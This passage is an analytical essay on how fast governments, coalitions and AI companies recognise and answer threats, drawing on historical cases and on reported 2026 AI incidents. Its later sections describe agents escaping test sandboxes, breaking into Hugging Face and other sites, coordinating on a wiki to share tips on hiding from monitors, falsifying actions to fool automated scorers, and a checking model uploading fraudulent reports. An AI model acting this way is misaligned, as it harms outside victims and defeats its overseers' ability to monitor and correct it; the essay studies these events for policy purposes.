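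The CARES Act also shows that the time a law takes depends heavily on when the count starts. Egan and colleagues say it took slightly over a week from the start of negotiations to signature. But to save time, the Senate put the text into an unrelated health-insurance tax bill that a congressman had introduced in January 2019. Counted from that bill's official introduction date, the CARES Act took 428 days, almost exactly as long as the anti-trafficking provision.

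The short intervals also start at the disaster rather than at the first signal. Al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies 37 months before the attacks of 2001, and investors started to panic about mortgages 13 months before Lehman failed. If an AI system's first undeniable act also made its advantage irreversible, a law passed two weeks later would be useless, so emergency legislation helps only if a smaller disaster comes first.

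In an emergency, Congress could use bills it has failed to pass as its "Break the Glass" plans. Until recently, it had few to choose from. Hung and colleagues found that only 38 of their 684 documents, which run up to January 2026, mention AI pursuing goals in conflict with human ones, and only 10 of those set out measures in any detail. These counts are approximate because a language model classified the documents. Congress has more bills to choose from now, but they don't share a goal. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists proposals that range from a voluntary system for reporting flaws to a pause on advanced AI development.

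### Deciding before the signal

A legislature can decide before an event who may act, under what conditions and in what way. When the signal comes, the decision lag is then the time one official needs to sign an order, rather than the time several hundred legislators need to agree.

Egan and colleagues describe several American powers of this kind. By declaring a national emergency, the president can activate more than 130 provisions already in federal law. The cybersecurity agency CISA can order civilian agencies to fix a weakness within days or even hours, and in 2024 it gave them two days to disconnect a compromised product. Agencies can also skip the usual public comment on a new rule when they have "good cause".

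These powers are rather poorly suited to dealing with a dangerous AI system. CISA's orders don't bind private companies unless they run systems for the government. The emergency statute that presidents invoke most often covers only threats that come largely from outside the United States, but US companies build the most capable AI systems. Egan and colleagues therefore want officials to write policy playbooks that set out which powers would apply to each kind of AI emergency. Writing one would at least show officials which emergencies no existing power covers, while there was still time to ask Congress for one.

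Two of the bills before Congress would fill part of the gap. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representative Ted Lieu plans to push for, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown, but only after an AI system has caused certain catastrophic incidents, which may be too late. It would also require companies to maintain the technical means to shut their systems down, which would remove much of the implementation lag.

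The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary act before any harm occurs, but only once convinced that the risk is imminent. The bill would therefore shorten the decision lag but not the recognition lag. A prearranged trigger would shorten both, if someone can name a condition that is easy to observe and occurs early enough.

### What to watch for and what to prepare

Chan and colleagues don't expect ordinary policymaking to keep up with an intelligence explosion. They want governments to prepare measures beforehand and activate them as evidence comes in.

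Most of the evidence would be inside the companies, so Chan and colleagues start with reporting. They suggest that governments consider requiring regular figures on three subjects:

- Whether an explosion is likely, including how each company divides its research spending between people, experiments and the running of AI researchers.
- Whether one has begun, including the share of research contributions that come from AI and the rate at which algorithms become more efficient.
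- Whether people are still in control, including who approves the wider internal use of a new system, how staff oversee it, and what has gone wrong.

Because a company could report these figures selectively, they also propose that independent evaluators test systems before the company uses them internally, or that auditors work inside the company. American nuclear power stations already have resident government inspectors, and large banks have resident examiners.

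The other proposals would shorten the later stages of a response. Governments could limit how much AI capabilities may increase within a given period, and agree with data centre operators on how to pause particular research workloads. They could also prepare and rehearse emergency plans for a loss of control, mass unemployment or an international crisis. Chan and colleagues note that legal and institutional safeguards can take years to set up, and the record in Europe and the United States supports this.

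They don't give a value of any indicator at which a government should act, and they leave the precise definition of an intelligence explosion to future work. A ministry that received all their figures would know much sooner that something unusual was happening, but it would still have to decide what to do.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND Corporation report that language models drafted and researchers directed and checked, suggests thresholds at which planners should revise any assumption that advanced AI is still far off. One is that AI systems can complete several-week software projects on their own. Another is that AI has substantially automated more than 50% of AI research.

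These are triggers for rethinking, and Sarma and colleagues warn against using them as triggers for action. They point out that AI systems have already passed professional examinations and a series of tests meant to stay hard for years, and that none of these milestones changed policy dramatically. Experts disagree about what crossing a threshold means, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can foresee. Sarma and colleagues would rather use the indicators to structure a continuing assessment than commit governments to a response in advance.

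This is a sensible reason not to let a benchmark score trigger an automatic shutdown, but it is a weaker objection to modest responses. A threshold could instead trigger a two-week inspection, and a false alarm would then do little harm. Nobody had promised to act when AI passed those examinations, so the lack of a reaction doesn't show that prearranged reactions fail.

Sarma and colleagues also think different policies should wait for different signals. Security measures should respond to what a model can do in tests, before its release. Help for displaced workers can wait until jobs disappear, but the programmes that deliver it take years to build and have to exist by then.

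### Objections to triggers

Thresholds go out of date. Since 1970, unemployment insurance in the United States has automatically given people extra weeks of benefits when the insured unemployment rate in their state passes a threshold. Over the following decades a smaller share of the unemployed claimed insurance, so the rate understated unemployment, and Congress had to pass separate extensions in one recession after another.

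AI thresholds could become outdated in the same way, but much faster. The FRONTIER Act covers developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. In Chan and colleagues' model, better software initially halves the computing power needed for a given capability every 4.5 months. After 18 months at that rate, matching a model that once needed 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup>. The Act would still cover the leading companies, because they keep training larger models, but it would not cover a developer that only matched their older ones.

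New York dropped its computing threshold for large developers before the RAISE Act took effect. It now uses annual revenue of more than $500 million, as California does, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Better software doesn't make a revenue threshold outdated, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. A secret project that sells nothing, like the one Kokotajlo imagined, might never reach the threshold. The EU lets the Commission adjust its computing threshold and designate individual models below it. This keeps the rule current but makes it depend on an official's judgment again.

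Governments can also abuse emergency powers. In 2013 a leak revealed that the National Security Agency had relied on one section of the Patriot Act to collect the phone records of most Americans, and in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the section didn't allow this. Congress had tried to guard against excess by giving 16 of the Act's provisions an expiry date, but in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent.

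Chan and colleagues see a similar danger in powers over AI research, which a government could use to slow every company except a favoured one. Since control of the most advanced AI might bring a decisive strategic advantage, it would be worth far more to a government than phone records. One safeguard would be to let an emergency order lapse after, say, 30 days unless a court renews it. The order could still take effect at once, so this would cause little delay, though it would help only while the courts remained independent.

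The most serious objection is that a trigger can't work if nobody outside the company can observe the condition. Companies use their newest systems internally first, and Chan and colleagues warn that a company could automate much of its research without outsiders noticing. Existing reporting laws either don't cover this kind of use adequately or don't specify which figures to report. Sarma and colleagues add that a company may be reluctant to publish such figures if its competitors don't.

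Whether a company had reached the 50% threshold would depend heavily on which measure it used. By August 2026, AI completed 26% of Anthropic's research work with little supervision, well below the threshold, but accounted for over 80% of its approved code, well above it. A company that wanted to avoid an inspection could truthfully report the lower figure. The trigger would therefore be useful only once a government had defined the measure itself and had inspectors in place to check it.

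## How long coalitions and treaties take to form

A law binds only the country that passes it, so governments facing a dangerous AI project abroad would need a coalition or a treaty. They would have to bargain with each other as well as reach agreement at home. In the five cases below, the first lasting commitment took between four months and almost 23 years.

| Threat | Start of the count | Time to the first lasting commitment | Time until it was in operation |
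|---|---|---|---|
| Nazi Germany | Conscription, March 1935 | 4 years, to the guarantee to Poland | 6 years 9 months, to the 26-nation alliance |
| Soviet Union | Czechoslovak coup, February 1948 | 13 months, to the North Atlantic Treaty | 3 years 1 month, to a joint military headquarters |
| Iraq | Invasion of Kuwait, August 1990 | 4 months, to the UN's authorization of force | 5½ months, to the first air attacks |
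| Nuclear weapons | Hiroshima, August 1945 | 22 years 11 months, to the Non-Proliferation Treaty | 24 years 7 months, to its entry into force |
| Ozone loss | Scientific warning, June 1974 | 13 years 3 months, to the Montreal Protocol | 14 years 6 months, to its entry into force |

### Military coalitions

On 16 March 1935 Hitler announced that Germany was bringing back conscription, which the Treaty of Versailles forbade. The first coalition against him formed four weeks later, when Britain, France and Italy met at Stresa and jointly condemned the move. It fell apart within a year, after Britain made a separate naval deal with Germany in June and Italy invaded Ethiopia in October.

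Britain almost tripled its defence spending between 1935 and 1938, but it did not promise to fight for a country in eastern Europe until 31 March 1939, when it guaranteed Poland's independence.

It's unclear how much of those four years was decision lag. A committee of senior British officials called Germany the "ultimate potential enemy" early in 1934, but Neville Chamberlain, the prime minister, still hoped in September 1938 that Hitler would be satisfied with the German-speaking parts of Czechoslovakia. German troops occupied Prague on 15 March 1939, and Chamberlain gave Poland the guarantee 16 days later. If recognition came only when Chamberlain gave up that hope, the decision took just over two weeks and nearly all the rest was recognition lag. This supports Betts's view that the worst delays come from leaders.

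The guarantee was also of little use to Poland, because Britain could not defend it. The Soviet Union, which might have helped, signed a pact with Germany in August and fought Germany only after being invaded in June 1941. The United States joined the war that December, after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and Germany declared war. By the time 26 countries formed their alliance on 1 January 1942, Germany controlled most of continental Europe. This was extremely late, but lock-in had not happened. The alliance still won, after tens of millions of deaths, because its members had far more people, oil and factories.

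The coalition against the Soviet Union formed faster. Communists took full control of Czechoslovakia on 25 February 1948, and five western European countries signed a defence treaty three weeks later, though they had been discussing one since January. The United States needed another year. It had never joined a peacetime alliance outside the Americas, the Senate had to approve the treaty by a two-thirds majority, and a presidential election took up the autumn. Twelve countries signed the North Atlantic Treaty on 4 April 1949.

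The North Atlantic Treaty did not create a joint army. NATO's members set up a joint command only after North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950, and its headquarters opened in April 1951. Until then they relied on what they already had, mainly American occupation troops in Germany and the American atomic bomb.

The Gulf War coalition was the fastest of the three. The UN Security Council condemned Iraq's invasion of Kuwait on the day it happened, 2 August 1990, and imposed a trade embargo four days later. American troops began arriving in Saudi Arabia within a week. The Council authorized force in November, and the air attacks began on 17 January 1991, 168 days after the invasion.

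Most of what this coalition needed was already in place. The United States had set up a military command for the region in 1983, and in July 1990 its staff rehearsed the defence of Saudi Arabia against Iraq. American engineers had supervised the building of Saudi bases far larger than the Saudi forces required. Ships loaded with equipment were waiting at Diego Garcia, an island in the Indian Ocean. The end of the Cold War freed an armoured corps in Germany and is also why the Soviet Union didn't veto the Council's resolutions.

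Even with all this, the coalition took more than five months, largely because it had to move over half a million troops and their equipment. Iraq allowed this buildup by stopping its army at the Saudi border in August, when the first lightly armed American paratroopers could hardly have held it back. Iraq also did not become much stronger in those months, whereas an AI system in the middle of a takeoff would.

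### Treaties on nuclear weapons and ozone

Governments recognized the danger of nuclear weapons almost immediately. In November 1945, three months after Hiroshima, the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada called for international control of atomic energy. In March 1946, the Acheson–Lilienthal report, written by an American committee, proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and its most dangerous nuclear plants. Under the report's plan, other countries had to have enough warning to respond if one country seized a plant to make bombs.

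Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, presented a version of the plan to the UN on 14 June 1946. He added punishments for violators that no country could veto. Under his plan, the United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet Union proposed that countries ban and destroy the bombs first and discuss controls afterwards. Each government wanted the other to take the first risk, and Stalin, who was building his own bomb, did not want foreign inspectors in the country. A UN commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not go ahead without Soviet consent.

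The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, 38 months after Baruch's speech. After that, an agreement among countries without the bomb could no longer keep it out of national hands. Britain, France and China had also tested bombs by 1964. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of July 1968 accepted these five nuclear powers, and the other members agreed not to acquire the bomb in return for civil nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament negotiations. Governments had taken almost 23 years after Hiroshima to agree on a much easier goal than the one they started with. Recognition lag can't explain the delay, since everyone knew about the bombing.

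Some nuclear agreements came much faster. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Washington and Moscow took eight months to agree on a direct communications link, the "hotline", and two more to switch it on. In July 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union needed less than two weeks to settle the text of a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They had failed for five years to agree on a complete ban, mainly because they disagreed about inspections. Leaving out underground tests solved this problem, because each side could detect most other tests from outside the other's territory, for instance with air filters like those that had detected the Soviet test in 1949.

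Recognition was slower with ozone. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers disputed this for years. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, while the European Community resisted strict international limits. If the American ban marks recognition by at least one government, countries took another nine and a half years to act together.

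The Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed governments only to research and general cooperation on protecting the ozone layer. In May, British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. Twenty-eight months later, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol to limit CFCs, before anyone had proved that CFCs were causing the loss. So governments can agree on costly limits while the science is still uncertain, though in this case the industry was already looking for substitutes.

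The Montreal Protocol initially required its members to cut CFC production by only half. But it allowed them to tighten the limits by a vote, without waiting for every country to ratify a new treaty, and in 1990 they agreed to phase the main CFCs out completely. Such a voting rule is a way of preparing part of a decision in advance. No one could control the effect lag, because CFCs stay in the air for decades, and Antarctic ozone will probably not return to its 1980 level until the 2060s.

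Scientists can also check compliance with the Montreal Protocol by measuring the air. In 2018 they found that emissions of a banned CFC were rising, and a year later they traced much of the increase to eastern China. An equally convenient test for AI is hard to imagine. A large data centre is easy to see, but from outside it looks much the same whether it is serving customers or training a dangerous model.

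### How often states balance

These coalitions are famous because they formed. To find out how often states fail to combine, political scientists have looked at much longer periods.

*Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth et al., 2007) examined eight international systems outside modern Europe, covering more than 2,000 years, and found no general tendency towards a balance of power. Assyria, Rome and the Chinese state of Qin all came to dominate their neighbours. Coalitions failed partly because each state hoped that others would take on the burden of resisting, and partly because some conquerors were good at drawing soldiers and taxes from the land they took. Qin also broke up hostile alliances by bribing ministers and offering members separate deals.

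Jack Levy and William Thompson's *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (2010), which covers the great powers of the last five centuries, found a more favourable record in Europe, where states often allied against the strongest land power. They allied far less often against the leading sea power, such as Britain in the nineteenth century, and the more dominant that power was, the fewer and smaller the coalitions became. Levy and Thompson argue that this is because land powers threatened to conquer their neighbours, while sea powers mostly wanted markets, which others could share.

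The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Wohlforth and colleagues asked whether balancing prevented domination, while Levy and Thompson counted alliances, including those that lost. Both reject the idea that states always balance against the strongest. They disagree about how far Europe's experience applies elsewhere. The crucial question for AI may be which sort of leader an AI project would resemble. A project that sold cheap medicines and software to half the world would look like a sea power, at least while it still needed customers.

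Neither study gives a typical delay in months, but an earlier one by Levy and Thompson offers a clue. They found that European states had a strong tendency to balance only when the leading power held about a third or more of the great powers' military strength. A state with a third has half as much as all the others together, so it needs to double its relative strength only once to match them. Germany took years to gain that much. If an AI project's strength doubled every 4.5 months and everyone else's stayed the same, a coalition that started to form at one third would have 4.5 months before the project was its equal. (This is an illustration, since software efficiency isn't military strength.)

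Randall Schweller's *Unanswered Threats* (2006) examines the domestic reasons why some states respond too weakly to threats, which he calls underbalancing. He attributes it to disagreement among leaders about the threat or the remedy, rivalry within the leadership, divisions in society, and governments' fear of losing power. France in the 1930s had all of these problems. Schweller chose his main cases because the response was puzzlingly weak, so they can't show how common underbalancing is. They do suggest that a coalition can form late because its members are divided at home, even if they trust each other.

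### AI summits

Governments have been meeting about advanced AI since November 2023, when Britain hosted a summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "catastrophic" harm. The declaration counts as recognition, at least on paper, and came less than a year after ChatGPT's release. It set no limits on AI and gave nobody the power to carry out inspections.

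At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made voluntary safety promises. In Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement. More than 80 countries endorsed a declaration at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, but it was again voluntary and dealt more with spreading the benefits of AI than with catastrophic risks. More governments signed over time, but the promises did not become stricter.

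The Council of Europe opened a legally binding AI treaty for signature in September 2024. It concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it lets members exempt activities that protect national security, so a secret military project could fall outside it.

### The US–China dialogue

The American and Chinese governments first held official talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, six months after their presidents agreed to hold them. No second round followed under President Biden. He and Xi Jinping did agree in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

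The United States and China resumed AI talks in September 2026, after OpenAI had admitted that its AI agents had broken into outside websites. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) describes a session held in the United States as part of the regular trade negotiations. It was the first under that arrangement, though the two countries had held AI talks before. Days later, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one.

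It is not clear whether that exchange took place. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two sides had confirmed the next round for 27 November. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that the round had happened or been called off. President Trump and Xi did meet in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Xi called for more coordination on AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The governments could say that this met the deadline, but an hour-long meeting that also covered trade and Taiwan is a poor substitute for a session between specialists.

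The incident channel was not ready either. On 10 November, more than six weeks after the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described it as something the two countries were establishing, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). That is not slow compared with the ten months the 1963 hotline took, but the hotline needed only two teleprinters and a cable between governments that knew where their own missiles were. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor asking whether the agreement defines an "incident" and who would answer on each side.

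The American and Chinese governments may also have little to report through an AI safety channel. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no federal law specifically requires American AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. The main American testing agency has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. China's government has more power over its companies but splits AI supervision among several agencies. A channel can shorten the time between one government recognizing a threat and the other recognizing it, but not the time it takes the first government to find out.

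After the Shenzhen talks, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, and not to let AI take major military action by itself. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. ("SI", for superintelligence, is Trump's preferred name for AI.) Volný's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that the Chinese account mentions human control of AI in general but no specific limits on military systems. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

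All of this amounts to talks and a published promise to set up a channel. A signed commitment to limit AI would be a further step, and limits that each side could check the other was keeping would be a much bigger one. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union took almost 18 years after Hiroshima to agree on the 1963 test ban, which covered only the tests that were easy to detect from outside. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told reporters before Shenzhen that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

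American policy makes such a treaty harder to foresee. According to VOA, Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, but Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a report in which he says both he and Xi want regulations. Schweller would expect this inconsistency to delay a response.

Countries are forming coalitions against each other more readily than against dangerous AI. In mid-November, the United States and nine partners, including Japan, India and Britain, signed a declaration on protecting the AI supply chain. etnet's *美與9國構建AI供應鏈安全框架* (2026) describes it as a response to technological competition with China. The group also plans to work on AI safety. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips and servers, and China objected. Such controls might slow a dangerous Chinese project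 but would not slow an American one. They also give China a reason to suspect that any limit the United States proposes is meant to preserve the American lead, as Stalin suspected of the Baruch Plan.

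## How quickly the AI incidents of 2026 were noticed and answered

Armies, viruses and gases behave differently from software, so the historical cases are an imperfect guide to AI. In July 2026 the public learned that AI systems had broken into another company's computers without anyone telling them to, and reports of similar incidents followed. These incidents show how quickly people notice and respond when AI systems exceed their instructions.

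All dates in the table are from 2026, and blank cells are unknown.

| Incident | When it happened | Detection by the developer | Notice to victim or government | Public disclosure | First official action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | |
| OpenAI agents enter Australia's Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September | By the prime minister | Hearing |
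| OpenAI model takes hospital data from a government site | 17 June | 13 August | | 15 October | |
| OpenAI model uses a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet | 26 June | September | | 15 October | |
| OpenAI agents use a German wiki as a message board | From mid-May | | | September, by outside researchers | |
| Anthropic models enter outside systems during tests | From April | | | 30 July | |
| Google incident | May | | | Confirmed in September | |
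| Incidents in UK AISI's own test runs | 25–28 July | | | Early August | |

Anthropic disclosed its incidents three to four months after the first one, and Google took three to five months to confirm its own. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, took about two weeks at most. It ran the tests itself and has no models to sell, so it probably had less reason to wait.

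### From the first sign to the alarm

In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit security flaws. The models worked as agents, acting on their own through software tools. OpenAI intended to keep them apart from each other and off the internet, but they got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this a "warning shot".

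There had been earlier warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several of them, and OpenAI gives the dates in a technical report:

- In late May, a team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and agents using the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a security test and advised that there was no need to stop the test.
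- On 5 July, after heavy use by the agents had brought down an internal service, staff found that the agents had taken control of it. They rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed on 7 July.
- On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems led to a wider investigation, which connected the agents to Hugging Face the next day.

Recognition therefore took 9 days counting from the break-in, 23 from the June alert, or about 55 from what the team saw in May. As with the Syrian divisions in 1973, people saw the activity early but thought it was harmless, because agents in a hacking test are supposed to hack. The May observation also didn't reach the leaders handling the July problem, who did not know about the agents' message board or did not understand its importance.

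Hugging Face noticed sooner, although the attack happened on a weekend. It cut off the intruders on 13 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, after reporting it to law enforcement. Hugging Face knew that an AI agent was responsible but not whose. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later the companies realized that they were probably investigating the same incident, because the login details that OpenAI had found in its agents' files matched those stolen from Hugging Face.

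The agents' later activity inside OpenAI, not the attack on Hugging Face, set off the 19 July alert. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have learned of its part in the attack only from Hugging Face, whose investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server.

OpenAI moved quickly once it understood what had happened. It blocked the test on 20 July, reported that the family of models was shut down by 23 July, and on 29 July shut down one more version that it had overlooked. Recognition took about 55 of the 64 days between the observation in May and that last shutdown.

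The agents moved even faster. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that more than 50 agents joined a new message board within a few hours of the first message on 8 July. About 1,200 eventually took part, and about 700 of them joined the attack. On 19 July the agents were still widening their access to OpenAI's systems almost five hours after the alert.

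OpenAI has since introduced something close to a prearranged trigger. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), automated monitors should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use.

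OpenAI says the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but the company had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident, so testing them on that incident provides little evidence of how well they would catch something new.

The agents were also far from dominating anyone. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete, and Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. OpenAI adds that its version of the scoring did not include the check the agents were trying to fool, so the attack gained them nothing. By the morning of 12 July, many agents had stopped because their test runs had ended, and the attack slowed. Chan and colleagues warn that more capable systems might keep operating outside their developer's computers, where the end of a test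 would not stop them.

These agents also weren't trying hard to deceive people. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained falsified actions, all on a small scale. When the agents explained why they had tampered, they said they wanted to fool the automated scorer. Investigators could therefore reconstruct most of what happened. If a system falsified its records to deceive its developer, recognition could take much longer than 55 days.

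### Incidents found in old records

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI began searching its records for others. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA vulneraron sitios y gastaron fondos* (2026) describes one from 17 June, in which a model in training was supposed to get one year of hospital statistics from a government website. When the site refused access, the model bypassed the site's controls and took 24 years of data. OpenAI discovered the incident on 13 August, when it ran its monitoring on old training records, and published it on 15 October.

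Detection took 57 days and publication another 63, during which OpenAI knew about the event but the public did not. The evidence had been in OpenAI's files since June and nobody had looked at it, so better sensors would not have sped up detection.

Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* reports that OpenAI's public list had grown to 19 incidents by mid-October. Most of them happened in May or June, but OpenAI identified or published them months later. In the hospital case, another AI model had been checking the answers but did not consistently flag the unauthorized behaviour. In an incident on 6 October, the checking model itself tried to upload fraudulent reports on the results of an evaluation. Automated checking may be the only way to examine so many records, but people will have to check the models that do it.

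Prokerala's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still searching about 50 petabytes of data, a task it expected could take months. By 26 September it had notified more than 100 organizations, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). The Hugging Face attack was still the most severe case it had found.

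The table therefore probably makes detection look faster than it is. An incident from June that takes nine months to find won't appear in any list until March 2027, and one that nobody ever finds won't appear at all. The historical cases probably make detection look slower than it was.

Some victims didn't know anything unusual had happened. *A Wikipédiát is megfúrták az OpenAI elszabadult ügynökei, belepiszkáltak ebbe-abba* (Infostart, 2026) reports that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, found unauthorized test edits by agents linked to OpenAI. The agents had also sent its sites millions of automated requests, which may have contributed to an outage in May. The foundation made this public only in October. Bots already accounted for 65% of its most resource-intensive traffic in 2025, so a few million more requests were easy to miss among what Wohlstetter called noise.

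Outside researchers discovered the German wiki case, finding more than 15,000 edits by agents that were using a community website to exchange tips on cheating, hacking and hiding from human monitors (Fortune, 2026). When moderators started deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a workaround for the others. The activity stopped abruptly after visitors connected to OpenAI had looked at the site. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports that OpenAI had known for weeks and chose not to announce it, on the grounds that it resembled cases the company had already described.

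On 16 September OpenAI published six more incidents and introduced a new internal process for reporting them (Fried and Sabin 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). It promised to be open even about incidents whose severity it had not yet settled, according to Sözcü's *Kullanıcıların ChatGPT'ye yüklediği fotoğraflar ortalığa saçıldı*. A month later it was still publishing incidents from June. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that two incidents OpenAI rated "critical" were discovered and disclosed months after they happened.

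A company may be unable to notify everyone affected by an incident, even if it wants to. Sözcü reports that OpenAI's agents uploaded 53 images from ChatGPT users to outside websites. OpenAI could not tell those users because it had removed the information linking the images to accounts to protect their privacy.

### What outsiders can't see

The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that OpenAI did not plan to release and that only a few of its staff used. In January, Kwon and Casper (2026) had explained in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* why such a system is hard for outsiders to notice.

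When a company releases a product, users complain about it, researchers test it, journalists write about it and competitors study it. A regulator can learn from all of them without relying on the company. None of this happens when the company uses a system only internally, even though such systems often have fewer safeguards and more access. An internal model may be able to change the company's code or start training runs, which a customer's chatbot can't do.

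Kwon and Casper describe three gaps in the rules. The law may not clearly cover internal use. California and New York require large developers to assess risks before they use a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither state defines the word. Internal systems also change continuously. Suppose a company assesses a model in January, then retrains it and gives it new tools every day in February. By March the model could be much more capable, but if the company judges each change to be minor, it need not report any of them separately. Its next quarterly summary may mention the difference, but regulators receive the summary without the underlying test results.

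The remaining gap is that regulators often need to know about a system before they can demand information about it. A 2025 federal bill would let the Department of Energy request a developer's code, data and models, but officials couldn't send a request to a developer they don't know the law covers, or ask about a model they have never heard of. New York will require large developers to register, which identifies the companies but not what they run internally. In Europe, companies must submit detailed reports on a model's capabilities when they put it on the market, so regulators may get only a general description of safety procedures for a model used only internally.

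The incidents of 2026 fit this account well. People outside OpenAI found the Hugging Face and wiki cases because the agents had left traces on other people's computers. When the agents took over an internal service in early July, they left no such traces, and the public learned of it only weeks later, from OpenAI. If a model had stayed inside the company's systems and corrupted the training of its successor, there would have been no outside victim to report it.

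Reporting deadlines would shorten only part of the delay. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September about the access to its Medicare portal, 84 days after it happened. Since OpenAI discovered the incident in August, detection took between 44 and 74 days, and OpenAI took another 10 to 40 days to notify the government. Kwon and Casper note that California gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York gives them 72 hours. If a 72-hour rule had covered this case and the clock had started at discovery, the government would have heard 7 to 37 days sooner, but detection would have taken just as long.

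Independent investigators can see more, but only what the company allows. Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI for a total of six days and read more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. They mainly examined the week of the attack and did not check OpenAI's account of the missed warnings or of its response. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from their report, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted. METR, which has called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents, acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

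Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* reports that five people told Reuters that staff had warned OpenAI's executives and board about security problems for years. The complaints included overly broad access to internal documents and poorly checked software, but they did not forecast rogue agents. They do suggest that the 55 days may understate how long people inside the company had known about the underlying weaknesses.

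### Pauses at OpenAI

OpenAI paused some of its work several times. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, it stopped running its most capable models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon allowed this again in a more limited form, then reviewed each type of work separately. On 25 July it ended all training and use of the model most responsible for the attack.

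On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. If the pause had ended by then, it began no later than 4 August, about two weeks after the company understood what had happened. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold that day.

These measures did not prevent another escape. In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again paused the training of its most capable models. During the pause it had teams of agents attack its own defences. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's finding that previously unknown weaknesses let the agents "escape sandboxes, move between systems, and reach the live internet". OpenAI fixed the weaknesses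 and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. The incident with the fraudulent reports happened five days later.

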